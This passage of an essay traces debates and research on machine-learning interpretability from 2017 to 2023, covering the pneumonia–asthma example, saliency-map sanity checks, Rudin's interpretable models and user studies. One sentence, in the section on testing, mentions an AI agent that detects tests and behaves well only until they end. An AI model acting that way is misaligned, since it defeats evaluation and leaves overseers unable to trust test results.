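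The tests had not caught this because researchers normally test a model on records held back from training, and these come from the same hospitals. Suppose that 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, that 30 percent would die at home, and that the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent. All the patients with asthma in the records got intensive care, so a model that predicts a 5 percent risk for them would score better on the test than one that predicts 30 percent. But if the hospital used the first model, it would send these patients home.

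| | Model that predicts 5% | Model that predicts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on held-back records | 0.0475 | 0.11 |
| Hospital's decision | send home | admit |
| Deaths per 100 patients with asthma | 30 | 5 |

The dangerous model has less than half the error of the safe one, and more test records of the same kind would only make this result more certain. The dangerous model correctly predicts what happens to such patients under the care they used to receive, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if it withdrew that care.

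In 2015, Caruana and several colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model, the kind he had presented in Barcelona. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where p is the patient's risk of dying and β₀ is a constant. Each xⱼ is one entry in the record, such as age or blood pressure. Each fⱼ is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data, so the risk can rise with age up to 60, stay level for a while and then jump. The last sum covers a small number of pairs of entries that matter in combination.

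In the made-up example above, a typical patient has a risk of 11 percent, which is −2.09 on the model's scale (the logarithm of 0.11/0.89). A patient who is the same except for asthma has a risk of 5 percent, or −2.94, so the asthma term is −0.85. A doctor who reads through the terms will see the negative number beside asthma and know that something is wrong. She can set it to zero, which gives the patient the same 11 percent risk as without asthma, or to +1.24, which gives 30 percent. Nothing else in the model changes. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so she would have no single number to find or correct.

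She might instead delete the asthma column and retrain the model, but the new model can learn the same mistake from other entries that indicate asthma, such as a prescription for an inhaler.

Caruana's worry is about errors like the asthma one that nobody has thought of. Once a hospital knows about the asthma error, it can write a test for it or add a rule that sends every patient with asthma to a ward. A readable model lets a doctor check every term without knowing beforehand which one to suspect. In an abstract from the February before the debate, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) wrote that the most accurate methods tend to be the least intelligible and that using them in health care can be dangerous despite their accuracy. At the symposium, by the reader's account, his main point was that faults in the testing show up only when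 people can interpret the results.

### Testing instead of explaining

LeCun argued that people already rely on things they can't explain, provided that someone has tested them well enough. His example was aspirin, which doctors gave to patients for decades before anyone learned how it worked, in about 1970. Regulators approve a drug because patients who took it did better than patients who didn't, and they welcome an explanation of the mechanism but don't require one. Similarly, a hospital trusts a surgeon because of her training and results, although nobody can trace how her brain reached a decision. If that is enough for drugs and surgeons, it is hard to see why a program should meet a higher standard. Requiring an interpretable model can also lead to deaths if it is less accurate, and LeCun said that he would rather have good predictions than good interpretability.

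The drug comparison is stronger than the pneumonia story first suggests, because a drug trial changes how patients are treated, unlike the test that missed the asthma error. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns 2,000 pneumonia patients, half to be treated on its doctors' usual judgment and half on the network's predictions, and one patient in ten has asthma. Of the roughly 100 patients with asthma in each half, about 5 would die under the doctors' judgment and, if the trial ran to the end, about 30 under the network's predictions. These deaths would show that the network was dangerous without anyone having to interpret it, and a monitoring committee would stop the trial long before the end.

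Having the network make predictions for real patients without showing them to the doctors would be a safer test, but it would miss the error, because the doctors would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care and the network's predictions would keep coming true. To find the error by testing, the hospital has to let the network make decisions, and some patients may die before the hospital finds it. The doctor who reads the additive model can find the same error in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk.

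Trials can also miss rare problems. If the network were wrong about a condition that one patient in a thousand has, the trial of 2,000 patients would include about two of them, and their deaths would look like chance. As a rule of thumb, if n patients go through a trial without a certain kind of harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000 patients without an incident, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. For a system that handles a million patients a year, that could mean a thousand cases a year. Drug trials have the same problem, which is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The organizers' own example of safety was the self-driving car, and they wanted to understand mistakes that were "rare but costly".

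A defender of testing could reply that reading a model has its own failures. The doctors spotted the asthma term because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. Where medicine has no settled view, doctors may leave a false pattern in the model because it looks plausible, or remove a true one because it surprises them. A trial does not depend on what anyone expects to find. How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on the data. On hospital records, Caruana's additive models did about as well as the opaque ones, which leaves little reason to accept an opaque model there. Additive models don't suit recognizing tumors in photographs, because a curve for each pixel would mean nothing to a doctor and would predict badly.

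LeCun apparently conceded only that one has to be careful in testing, but careful testing requires a lot. For the pneumonia network, it would mean an experiment on patients, with a control group, enough people with each relevant condition and some monitoring afterwards. Retraining the network on next year's records would in effect produce a new drug, which the hospital would need to test again. Few buyers of machine-learning software ran such tests in 2017. A hospital that used LeCun's argument to justify a network with a good score on held-back records would therefore be relying on the credibility of clinical trials without having run one.

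The comparison also assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the trial. This is reasonable for a pill and usually for a pneumonia model, as long as the patients and their treatment stay the same. It would fail for the kind of agent described in the first section, which can detect a test and behave well until the test ends. All the examples in the accounts of the debate concern application safety, where this problem hardly arises.

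LeCun took part in another, better-known dispute the same week. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting the conference's Test of Time award, said that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. LeCun called this insulting and wrong. LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argued that understanding is good, but that in the history of technology working devices have almost always come before the theory. Rahimi wanted to know why training methods work in general, which is close to what Lipton had called algorithmic transparency, whereas Caruana wanted to know what one trained model had learned about one disease. Caruana learned from the additive model, without any general theory of training, that the pneumonia network was wrong about asthma, and even a complete theory would not have shown him this. In both disputes, however, LeCun held that people don't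 have to understand a working system before they use it.

### Who won't accept it?

Lipton, who had questioned the meaning of interpretability the year before, contributed a paper that took neither side. Its title, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), is a reason researchers often gave for making models interpretable. Lipton thought the discomfort behind it was well-founded, and asked whether software with no concept of a loan should decide who gets one. But he didn't think the doctor's supposed refusal was a sufficient basis for a field of research. He thought someone would have to find out exactly what each group won't accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable and possible.

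He complained that technical solutions had "arrived ahead of technical questions". In his view, researchers heard a demand for interpretable models and proposed algorithms to meet it, but seldom asked what purpose these would serve. They also blamed neural networks for problems common to all supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict answers from examples with known answers. They did not ask whether a new kind of model could provide what people wanted, or whether the problem lay in supervised learning itself.

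Caruana's example is a good test here because the asthma error was not peculiar to neural networks. The rule-learning program and the additive model made it too, and so will any sufficiently accurate method that learns to predict death from those records. The doctor wants to know what will happen to this patient if she sends him home. The records can't answer that causal question without further assumptions, because almost no patients with asthma went home. A readable model helps her notice the gap, but she has to get the right figure, 30 percent, from medical knowledge or an experiment. On this view, the debate's motion left out the more useful question of what the hospital should have been predicting.

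People in the hospital also want different things from the network. The discharge doctor wants a reason to overrule it in a particular case. The manager who buys it wants to know how many patients it will harm, which a good trial would show better than any explanation could. A patient sent home on its recommendation may want grounds for a complaint. LeCun's argument is strong for the manager but weak for the patient, who gets little from hearing that the system works well on average.

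FICO, the American company behind the best-known credit scores, launched the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge at the symposium. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, its partners were Google, MIT, Oxford, Imperial College London, UC Berkeley and UC Irvine. FICO released anonymized applications for home-equity credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, and competitors had to predict who would repay and explain their predictions. The headline partners that FICO (2018) listed the following April included the Department of Defense but not Google.

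The winners came from IBM, Duke and New York University. FICO gave the first prize to the team whose explanations scored highest on a test with a data scientist who knew the subject but could not see the model's prediction. The score depended on how useful the explanations were to that person and how long they took to go through. This was the kind of user study that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for, and it ruled out explanations that only sound good to someone who already knows the answer. But because the user was a data scientist, a high score is no evidence that an explanation would help an applicant who has been refused credit and wants to know what to change or whether the refusal was lawful. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke entered a model that people could read directly, and she later used the competition in her case against explaining black boxes.

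### The argument since 2017

The debate did not settle whether interpretability is necessary, partly because the question as reported didn't specify a purpose. It did produce two arguments that survive in much the same form. The asthma case shows that a good score on held-out records doesn't make a model safe to use, and nothing LeCun is reported to have said answers that. His argument shows that a real trial can establish that a model is safe enough to use even if no one understands it. Caruana's example doesn't refute this, since a trial would have caught the error. The remaining disagreement is practical and concerns how often people can run such trials, how much harm they would have to accept to learn from them, and how rare the dangerous cases are. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given this type of answer in February 2017, when they exempted well-studied systems from the need for explanation.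 The pneumonia network would clearly not have been exempt.

Caruana continued to make his case a year later in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop on speech and language. In the abstract, he argued that people in fields such as health care need to understand, validate, edit and trust a model, and that this limits how accurate a model they can safely use. The need to edit a model goes beyond the debate. A trial can show that the pneumonia network is dangerous, but the hospital can't repair it except by training another one, which might not be safe either.

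Others continued to argue LeCun's side, often without mentioning the debate. *Trust in AI* (2022) states in its full title that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the black box is both. This claim is open to the question Lipton raised in 2016, whether trust means confidence in a model's accuracy or willingness to hand over control. A patient can come to trust the pneumonia network by using it and seeing that its predictions are right, but it could still be wrong about him if he has asthma.

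Kyunghyun Cho, LeCun's colleague at New York University, returned to the comparison with drugs in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' answers to the same questions. He called interpretability an extra feature that can be extremely useful but may not be needed to build and deploy deep-learning systems, and asked whether people could approach these systems as they approach prescribing drugs. He also thought interpretability could greatly widen the range of uses for these systems, a larger concession than LeCun is reported to have made in Long Beach. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how far AI systems understand what they process, called interpretability one of the most important challenges for deep learning. According to another passage in the collection, the economic role of an interpretability method is often "to placate a consumer". Lipton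 had suspected roughly the same of solutions offered before anyone had asked the question.

By 2023, chatbots could explain their own answers on request, so a hospital could ask one why it had rated a patient as low-risk. Cho did not count this as interpretability, because for him the word means knowing the mechanism that produced a prediction, and a language model's explanation of its own answer may not reflect that mechanism.

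## Tests of explanations, 2018–2022: are they faithful, and do they help people?

The third WHI took place in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, seven months after the debate in Long Beach. ICML (2018) lists 17 papers in the proceedings, and each got a ten-minute talk. By then researchers had many methods for explaining black boxes but few ways to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and some speakers presented tests for doing so.

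Sara Hooker, Been Kim and two colleagues tested feature attributions on images. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked as most important with an uninformative color, retrained the network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy might fall simply because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. If a method finds the right pixels, replacing them should reduce accuracy more than replacing random ones, but for several popular methods it did not. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main conference in 2019 under a new title, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

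The hospital network shows a limit of this test. Suppose almost every patient with a recent stay also has a discharge letter. If the analyst blanks out the stay and retrains, the new network will use the letter instead and predict about as well as before. The test would count the stay as unimportant, although the original network used it. Retraining shows what information the data contain, which may differ from the information the original network used.

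David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola tested whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and found that existing methods did poorly on their measures. Unstable explanations are suspect, but if a network's output changes abruptly between two similar inputs, their explanations should differ too.

### Scrambling the network

The best-known test came out three months after the Stockholm meeting and concerned saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. A network that classifies birds in photographs computes a score for each kind of bird, and a saliency map colors the pixels that supposedly matter most to the highest score. These maps look convincing because they tend to highlight the bird.

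Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), again including Been Kim, reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. They presented an earlier version at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and the final version in the main track of NeurIPS that December. It was never a WHI paper, but it built on one from Stockholm, by Junghoon Seo and colleagues, about maps that average over noisy copies of an image.

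In their first test, they took Inception v3, a widely used network trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the image. After each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original. By the end, the network could no longer recognize birds. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

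In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argued, for example, that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

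| Method | What it computes for each pixel | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly | map changes |
| GradCAM | how strongly the surrounding region raises the score, judged from the last layer that keeps track of position | map changes |
| Gradient × input | the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | outline of the bird remains, signs change |
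| Integrated gradients | gradients summed along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | outline of the bird remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | almost no change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass their sanity checks, but guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM fail. An engineer can't use a saliency map to debug a network if the map would look the same for a broken one.

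Gradient × input and integrated gradients were harder to judge. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, but two numerical comparisons of the maps gave different results. Both were rank correlations, which order the pixels of each map from least to most important and compare the two orders, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation stayed high when it ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the bird, but fell to zero almost at once when it took the sign into account.

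For example, an image might have four black pixels, with a value of 0, and four white pixels, with a value of 1. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the black pixels get a score of zero whatever the network has learned.

| | Four black pixels | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Scrambled network | 0 | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

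If the map shows only the size of each number, the four white pixels are bright and the rest are dark for both networks. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.86. With the signs included, it is 0.03, because the networks differ in which white pixels favor the answer. The map of sizes therefore mostly shows the image itself. The effect was strongest for handwritten digits, whose background is zero. The digit was still clearly visible in maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for real explanations.

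They traced the failure of guided backpropagation partly to edges. An edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without training or a network, produced output strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. They worked through a small case to see why. In a network with a single layer that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image and adds up the positive results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, the same positions are positive everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the outline of a wing, the pattern changes, so the outline shows up in the map whether or not the network has learned anything about wings.

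Failing the test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is sound. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, since new weights would give new noise. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would be seen as a step toward better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Replies to the sanity checks

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied to the earlier version in June 2018. They blamed the result on the analysis, which ignored the signs and counted pixels that get zero automatically because they match the blank image. In the eight-pixel example, just leaving out the black pixels lowers the correlation of the sizes from 0.86 to 0. With both corrections, they found no correlation between the integrated gradients of a trained network and those of a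 random one. Their reply defends the method's numbers but does less to defend the pictures, and they agreed that more work was needed on how viewers read the pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the test itself. In a photograph of one bird against a plain sky, the bird is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network's map and a random network's map may look alike even though the trained network does use the bird. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determined the label. It compared a network trained to name the shape, another trained to name the digit, and a third with random weights. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object the network was trained to name, and their maps looked clearly different from the random network's. Both methods pass the test on these images,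 so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

This is a serious objection to ranking methods by the 2018 results. Suppose a doctor suspects that a network for reading chest X-rays relies on a marker in the corner of the film rather than on the lung. The X-ray is then a two-object image, and guided backpropagation might answer her question even though it failed the original test. But she would have to know which two objects to compare. If she only wants to find out whether a single convincing map reflects anything the network has learned, the 2018 warning still applies. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* also acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct saliency maps are, which is a problem for every test of this kind.

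Researchers kept using the test anyway. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, credits it with a new way of judging explanations and notes that for some methods the metrics disagreed with the visuals. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in explanations, scrambles its own model layer by layer and reports the falling correlations as evidence that its maps depend on the weights.

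### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

According to ICML's program, Cynthia Rudin gave the first invited talk in Stockholm, an hour on recent algorithms for interpretable machine learning. In the abstract of another talk that year, part of *Interpretable modeling and understanding variables*, she listed the models she was working on, including short lists of if-then rules and neural networks that classify a picture by comparing it with learned examples, called prototypes.

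Rudin's main argument was that a hospital or a court should use interpretable models and stop trying to explain black boxes. She published a short version at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2018 and the full article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2021), a lecture on the article, defines a black box as a formula that is "either too complicated to understand or proprietary". An interpretable model obeys constraints specific to its field that make its computations easier to follow.

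One of her reasons is that explanations of a black box can't be fully faithful. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case would be a full copy, and people could use it instead of the original. So some explanations must be wrong, and users don't know which. LIME's sum for the hospital network, for example, was wrong for all four versions of the patient's record. A doctor who relies on the sum will misjudge some patients for whom the network was right, or trust the network because of factors it did not use.

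Rudin's main case was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and reported that race affected them even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objected that this model was only an explanation of COMPAS. If COMPAS uses age in a way the simple model can't express, the model may use race to make up the difference even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because the formula is secret. In her lecture, Rudin also describes Glenn Rodriguez, whom a parole board refused release because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, and warns that a typing error in such a score can add years to someone's time in prison. A prisoner can't easily prove that an error mattered if he doesn't know how much each answer counts.

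Organizations accept these drawbacks partly because they think they are buying accuracy. Rudin argued that for records whose entries already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests, there is often little or nothing to buy. An algorithm from her group learned the following rule list from Florida court records:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
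- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict none.

It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin argued that such results are to be expected, because most data sets can be fitted by many models of nearly equal accuracy, and if there are enough of these models, people can probably read at least one of them. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

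Her abstract for a 2021 talk, also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives two other reasons why black boxes persist. Companies can profit more easily from a model that customers can't copy, and complicated models are much easier to build than interpretable ones. For example, finding the best short rule list means searching an enormous number of combinations, and somebody who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable there. That may be too much work for a hospital with one analyst.

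Many researchers did not accept Rudin's claim about accuracy. The organizers of *XXAI*, a 2020 ICML workshop on explainable AI, wrote that models had gained predictive power "often at the expense of interpretability". Both sides had evidence because they were mostly thinking of different kinds of data. Rudin's cases were tables of records, like those of Caruana's pneumonia patients, while the organizers considered heatmaps for image classifiers the field's leading success. A readable image model has to find meaningful parts of an image before it can add them up.

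For images, Rudin's group developed the prototype network, which can show the user that a bird's head resembles the head in a certain training picture. *HIVE* (2021) tested whether this kind of explanation helps people. In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, it compared GradCAM with three models that have built-in explanations, including the prototype network. Participants tended to believe a prediction that came with an explanation even when the prediction was wrong, and the explanations didn't let them tell right answers from wrong ones. These results are compatible with Rudin's point about faithfulness, since people can misread a faithful explanation and still accept a wrong prediction. But they weaken the case for the practical benefit she expected from interpretable models, at least for images and untrained users.

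A reader can also understand the rule list above and still reject it. It predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and it treats young men as a risk based only on their age and sex. Rudin would answer that people can raise these objections only because they can see the rules. That seems right to me, but a court that adopts a readable list still has to decide whether the list is just.

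### What people do with explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked in 2017 for experiments with people, and a few researchers now ran them. Judging by the titles, only one of the 17 Stockholm papers was such an experiment. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied whether telling people a model's accuracy changes how much they trust it. They did not test any explanations.

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also worked on the most influential experiment of the period, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and two others. It circulated from 2018 and appeared in 2021 at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, influencing the workshops from outside. The team preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,800 participants over several experiments. Participants saw descriptions of New York apartments and a model's estimate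 of each price. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. All the models gave the same prices, so any difference in participants' behavior had to come from the presentation.

People who saw the formula with two inputs were best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than the others did. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, for example about an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The team suspected that the extra numbers overloaded them.

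These results conflict with the hope that each level of evaluation could serve as a proxy for the next, since participants got better at forward simulation but worse at catching errors. In Caruana's asthma story, doctors had time to read the model before anyone used it, while these participants had to price one apartment after another. A nurse with a ward full of patients is probably closer to the participants' position.

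Slack, Friedler and colleagues presented *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) at the NeurIPS workshop on human-centric machine learning. They asked 1,000 participants to work out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network would output, and what it would output if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic steps rose, and participants did better with the trees and regressions than with the networks. These results support the idea that Lipton's simulatability can be measured, but they leave open whether people who can work through a model make better decisions with it.

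For *Interpreting Interpretability*, presented at CHI in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, studied professional data scientists. They watched 11 use two tools, one for Caruana's additive models and one for SHAP, on data that contained common faults, and then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, taking the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound. Using an inherently interpretable model, as one of the tools did, was not enough to prevent this. The researchers did not test whether training would help.

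Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organizations to learn who was using explanations in practice. They did the study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, and presented it as *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2020. In *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang (2020) report the main finding that most organizations using explanations gave them to their own engineers for debugging, and few gave them to the people the model affected. Interviews at this scale can't give reliable percentages, but they suggest that most explanations never reached the patients or loan applicants whom researchers said they would help.

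The Partnership then held a one-day meeting in February 2020 with engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. Participants warned that an explanation may work against its purpose. For instance, explaining why software labeled a social media post as misinformation could entrench what the reader already believed. They also recommended showing a prediction's uncertainty alongside its explanation. The deployment study reached the workshops through the paper on that meeting, which was a poster at XXAI and a short talk at WHI that July.

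### What became of WHI, and how much the workshops changed

WHI joined a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning* (2019), held on 14 June in Long Beach. The organizers counted it as the fourth WHI. The call for papers covered interpretability, data labeling, and choosing which examples to learn from. Interpretability had part of the afternoon, with an hour of contributed talks and a 75-minute discussion of a California law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial. Voters rejected the law the following year. Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, led the discussion with Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI.

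WHI returned under its own name on 17 July 2020, online because of the pandemic, while the human-in-the-loop workshop continued separately. ICML's *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2020) announced a special focus on interpretability in practice, and the invited speakers fit that focus. Finale Doshi-Velez was the only machine-learning researcher among the five. The others were Mason Kortz and Sandra Wachter, who work on law, the statistician Donald Rubin, and Li Xuchun of Singapore's financial regulator. The call added topics such as deploying interpretability at scale and auditing models, but the description on the conference site repeated the 2017 text almost word for word. The 2020 workshop appears to have been the last WHI.

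XXAI met the next day. Its organizers wanted to move beyond heatmaps and image classifiers, but they also described "robust heatmap-based explanations" as one of the field's important successes, less than two years after the sanity checks. ICML's *Poster Session 2* (2020) lists 15 posters from the workshop, and nearly all present methods, such as ways to explain clusters, random forests or the behavior of game-playing agents. Judging by its title, only the Partnership's paper was mainly about the people who receive explanations. One poster, on Rudin's side of the argument, presented a version of the additive model in which a small neural network learns each curve. The book *xxAI* (2022) collects revised papers from the workshop. ICML's *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery* (2020), a third workshop that year, was about using interpretability to learn about nature, as the Barcelona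 organizers had proposed in 2016.

At NeurIPS, interpretability became part of the broader subject of human-centered machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Been Kim were among the five invited speakers at the *Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning* in December 2019, which covered fairness, accountability, privacy and interpretability. Adrian Weller, who had helped run WHI since 2017, helped organize both this workshop and NeurIPS's *Human Centered AI* workshop in 2021. The 2019 workshop dealt with application safety in a broad sense. Its organizers were concerned about discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democracy, and its speakers' fields included medicine and welfare programs.

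By the 2022 edition, explainable AI was the subject of one panel out of eight, alongside panels on large models, creativity and data work (NeurIPS, 2022). Submissions were position papers of one or two pages, which left little room to report experiments, but some posters did report studies with people. In one study, 30 programmers worked faster when a tool highlighted the parts of AI-written code that they were likely to edit. This kind of transparency was more useful than what many saliency maps offered, though it did not explain the model. A poster by Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati came nearer to advanced-AI risk than most of the program. They applied ideas from explainable AI to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, which they called a central safety problem.

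The workshops therefore changed unevenly. Lawyers, regulators and designers joined the invited speakers and panelists, and papers testing faithfulness became routine. Experiments measuring whether explanations help people remained rare in the programs, and the largest went to CHI, where reviewers knew how to judge them and a paper counted as a publication. As late as 2022, Thu Nguyen and Jichen Zhu presented a poster asking explainable AI researchers to find out what their users needed before designing anything for them.

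## Workshops without a regular series, 2021–2023

The last WHI met in July 2020, and the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024. ICML had at least one workshop mainly about interpretability or explanation every year from 2021 to 2023, and NeurIPS had one in 2021 and two in 2023. No general workshop was held again, and the only one that became a series was a specialized workshop on healthcare.

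### 2021: four workshops

ICML's *Workshops* for 2021 lists 30 workshops, three of them on interpretability. The closest to WHI in scope was *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI*, which Quanshi Zhang and five others held online on 23 July. Their description mostly lists what the field lacked: a theoretical definition of explainable AI, a widely used formulation of even one explanation task, a settled way to check whether an explanation is correct, and a dependable way to use explanations to build better networks. Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained about the missing definitions and tests four or five years earlier.

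Many of the speakers were familiar too. Doshi-Velez and Rudin gave invited talks, and Mukund Sundararajan, a co-inventor of integrated gradients who had replied to the sanity checks paper, gave one called "Analysis Not Explainability".

The workshop's proceedings include two papers by Felix Biessmann on testing explanations. In *A Turing Test for Transparency*, he and Viktor Treu asked people to guess whether a person or an algorithm had produced an explanation. An explanation passed if they did no better than chance. Most participants couldn't tell the difference, even for basic methods. Passing is a low bar because an explanation can look human and still misdescribe the model. In the other paper, he reports that measures of explanation quality that involve people don't correlate with measures that leave people out. If that holds generally, it is a problem for functionally-grounded evaluation,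 which depends on measurable stand-ins tracking what people understand.

The first workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare also took place at ICML that summer. Its organizers wanted doctors to be able to trust and check predictions, because medicine requires "a higher level of safety and security". Their concern was application safety, as it was in the theory workshop's examples of medical diagnosis, finance and autonomous driving.

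ICML's third workshop was about algorithmic recourse, which means telling people rejected by a model what they could change. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 54, mostly because he is 22. A feature attribution would rank his age first, which is accurate, but he can't change his age. If he gains two points for every $1,000 of debt he pays off, recourse would mean telling him to pay off $3,000. But that may use up his savings, and if savings also earn points, he could end up no closer to 60. The organizers therefore listed causality among the technical problems, and they also listed the law and the psychology of how people act on such advice.

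In December, Roberto Capobianco, Biagio La Rosa and four others ran the NeurIPS workshop *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*. They limited it to explanations for developers who know their models well and need to find faults in them, and called debugging "a nightmare for practitioners". Alice Xiang was one of the organizers, and the focus fitted the interviews she had done with Bhatt and other colleagues, which found that most organizations using explanations gave them to their own engineers.

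The website of the 2021 workshop XAI4Debugging lists 20 accepted papers. One of them, by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah, addressed the problem that nobody knows what the correct attribution is. They altered the data so that the correct answer was known. In the hospital example, this would mean replacing the real outcomes with coin flips and adding a code to each record that matches the flip. A network that predicts well on new records must then be using the code, so an attribution method that credits the patient's age is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found faults in several common methods. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted code is simpler than the overlapping entries that a real network combines.

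Julius Adebayo, who had led the work on the sanity checks, gave a talk on why such methods struggle to detect that a model relies on something irrelevant. In related experiments, he and his colleagues trained networks to depend on planted signals and found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for. The doctor is in this position when she examines a chest X-ray network without suspecting the marker in the corner of the film. The finding also limits Caruana's hope that explanations would reveal errors nobody had thought of, although he was relying on models that people can read directly.

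### 2022 and 2023

In 2022, the second healthcare workshop was the only one of the 33 listed in ICML's *Workshops* (2022) that was mainly about interpretability. Other workshops dealt with some of the same problems. One covered models that rely on spurious correlations, such as those with the type of scanner that took a chest X-ray, but its organizers emphasized training and testing methods over explanations. NeurIPS seems to have had no workshop mainly about interpretability that year, and the closest it came was the explainable AI panel at the Human Centered AI workshop.

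The healthcare workshop, IMLH (2023), met for the third time on 28 July 2023 as part of ICML (2023). Its organizers hoped to contribute to "autonomous clinical decision systems", although the workshop was about letting doctors check predictions.

One invited speaker there described a flaw in several methods that train a second network, the explainer, to pick the few entries that matter for each patient. The explainer scores well if a third network can predict the outcome from the picked entries alone. But the best-scoring explainer makes the prediction itself and encodes it in its choice of entries. For example, it could pick age for every patient it predicts will return and blood pressure for everyone else. The third network would then predict well without using either value, and the doctor would get an explanation unrelated to why the patient is at risk.

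The next day's ICML workshop, *Could it have been different?* (2023), is a borderline case. It was about counterfactuals, or "what if" reasoning, and started from human thought and the mathematics of causation, although recourse is one use of such reasoning.

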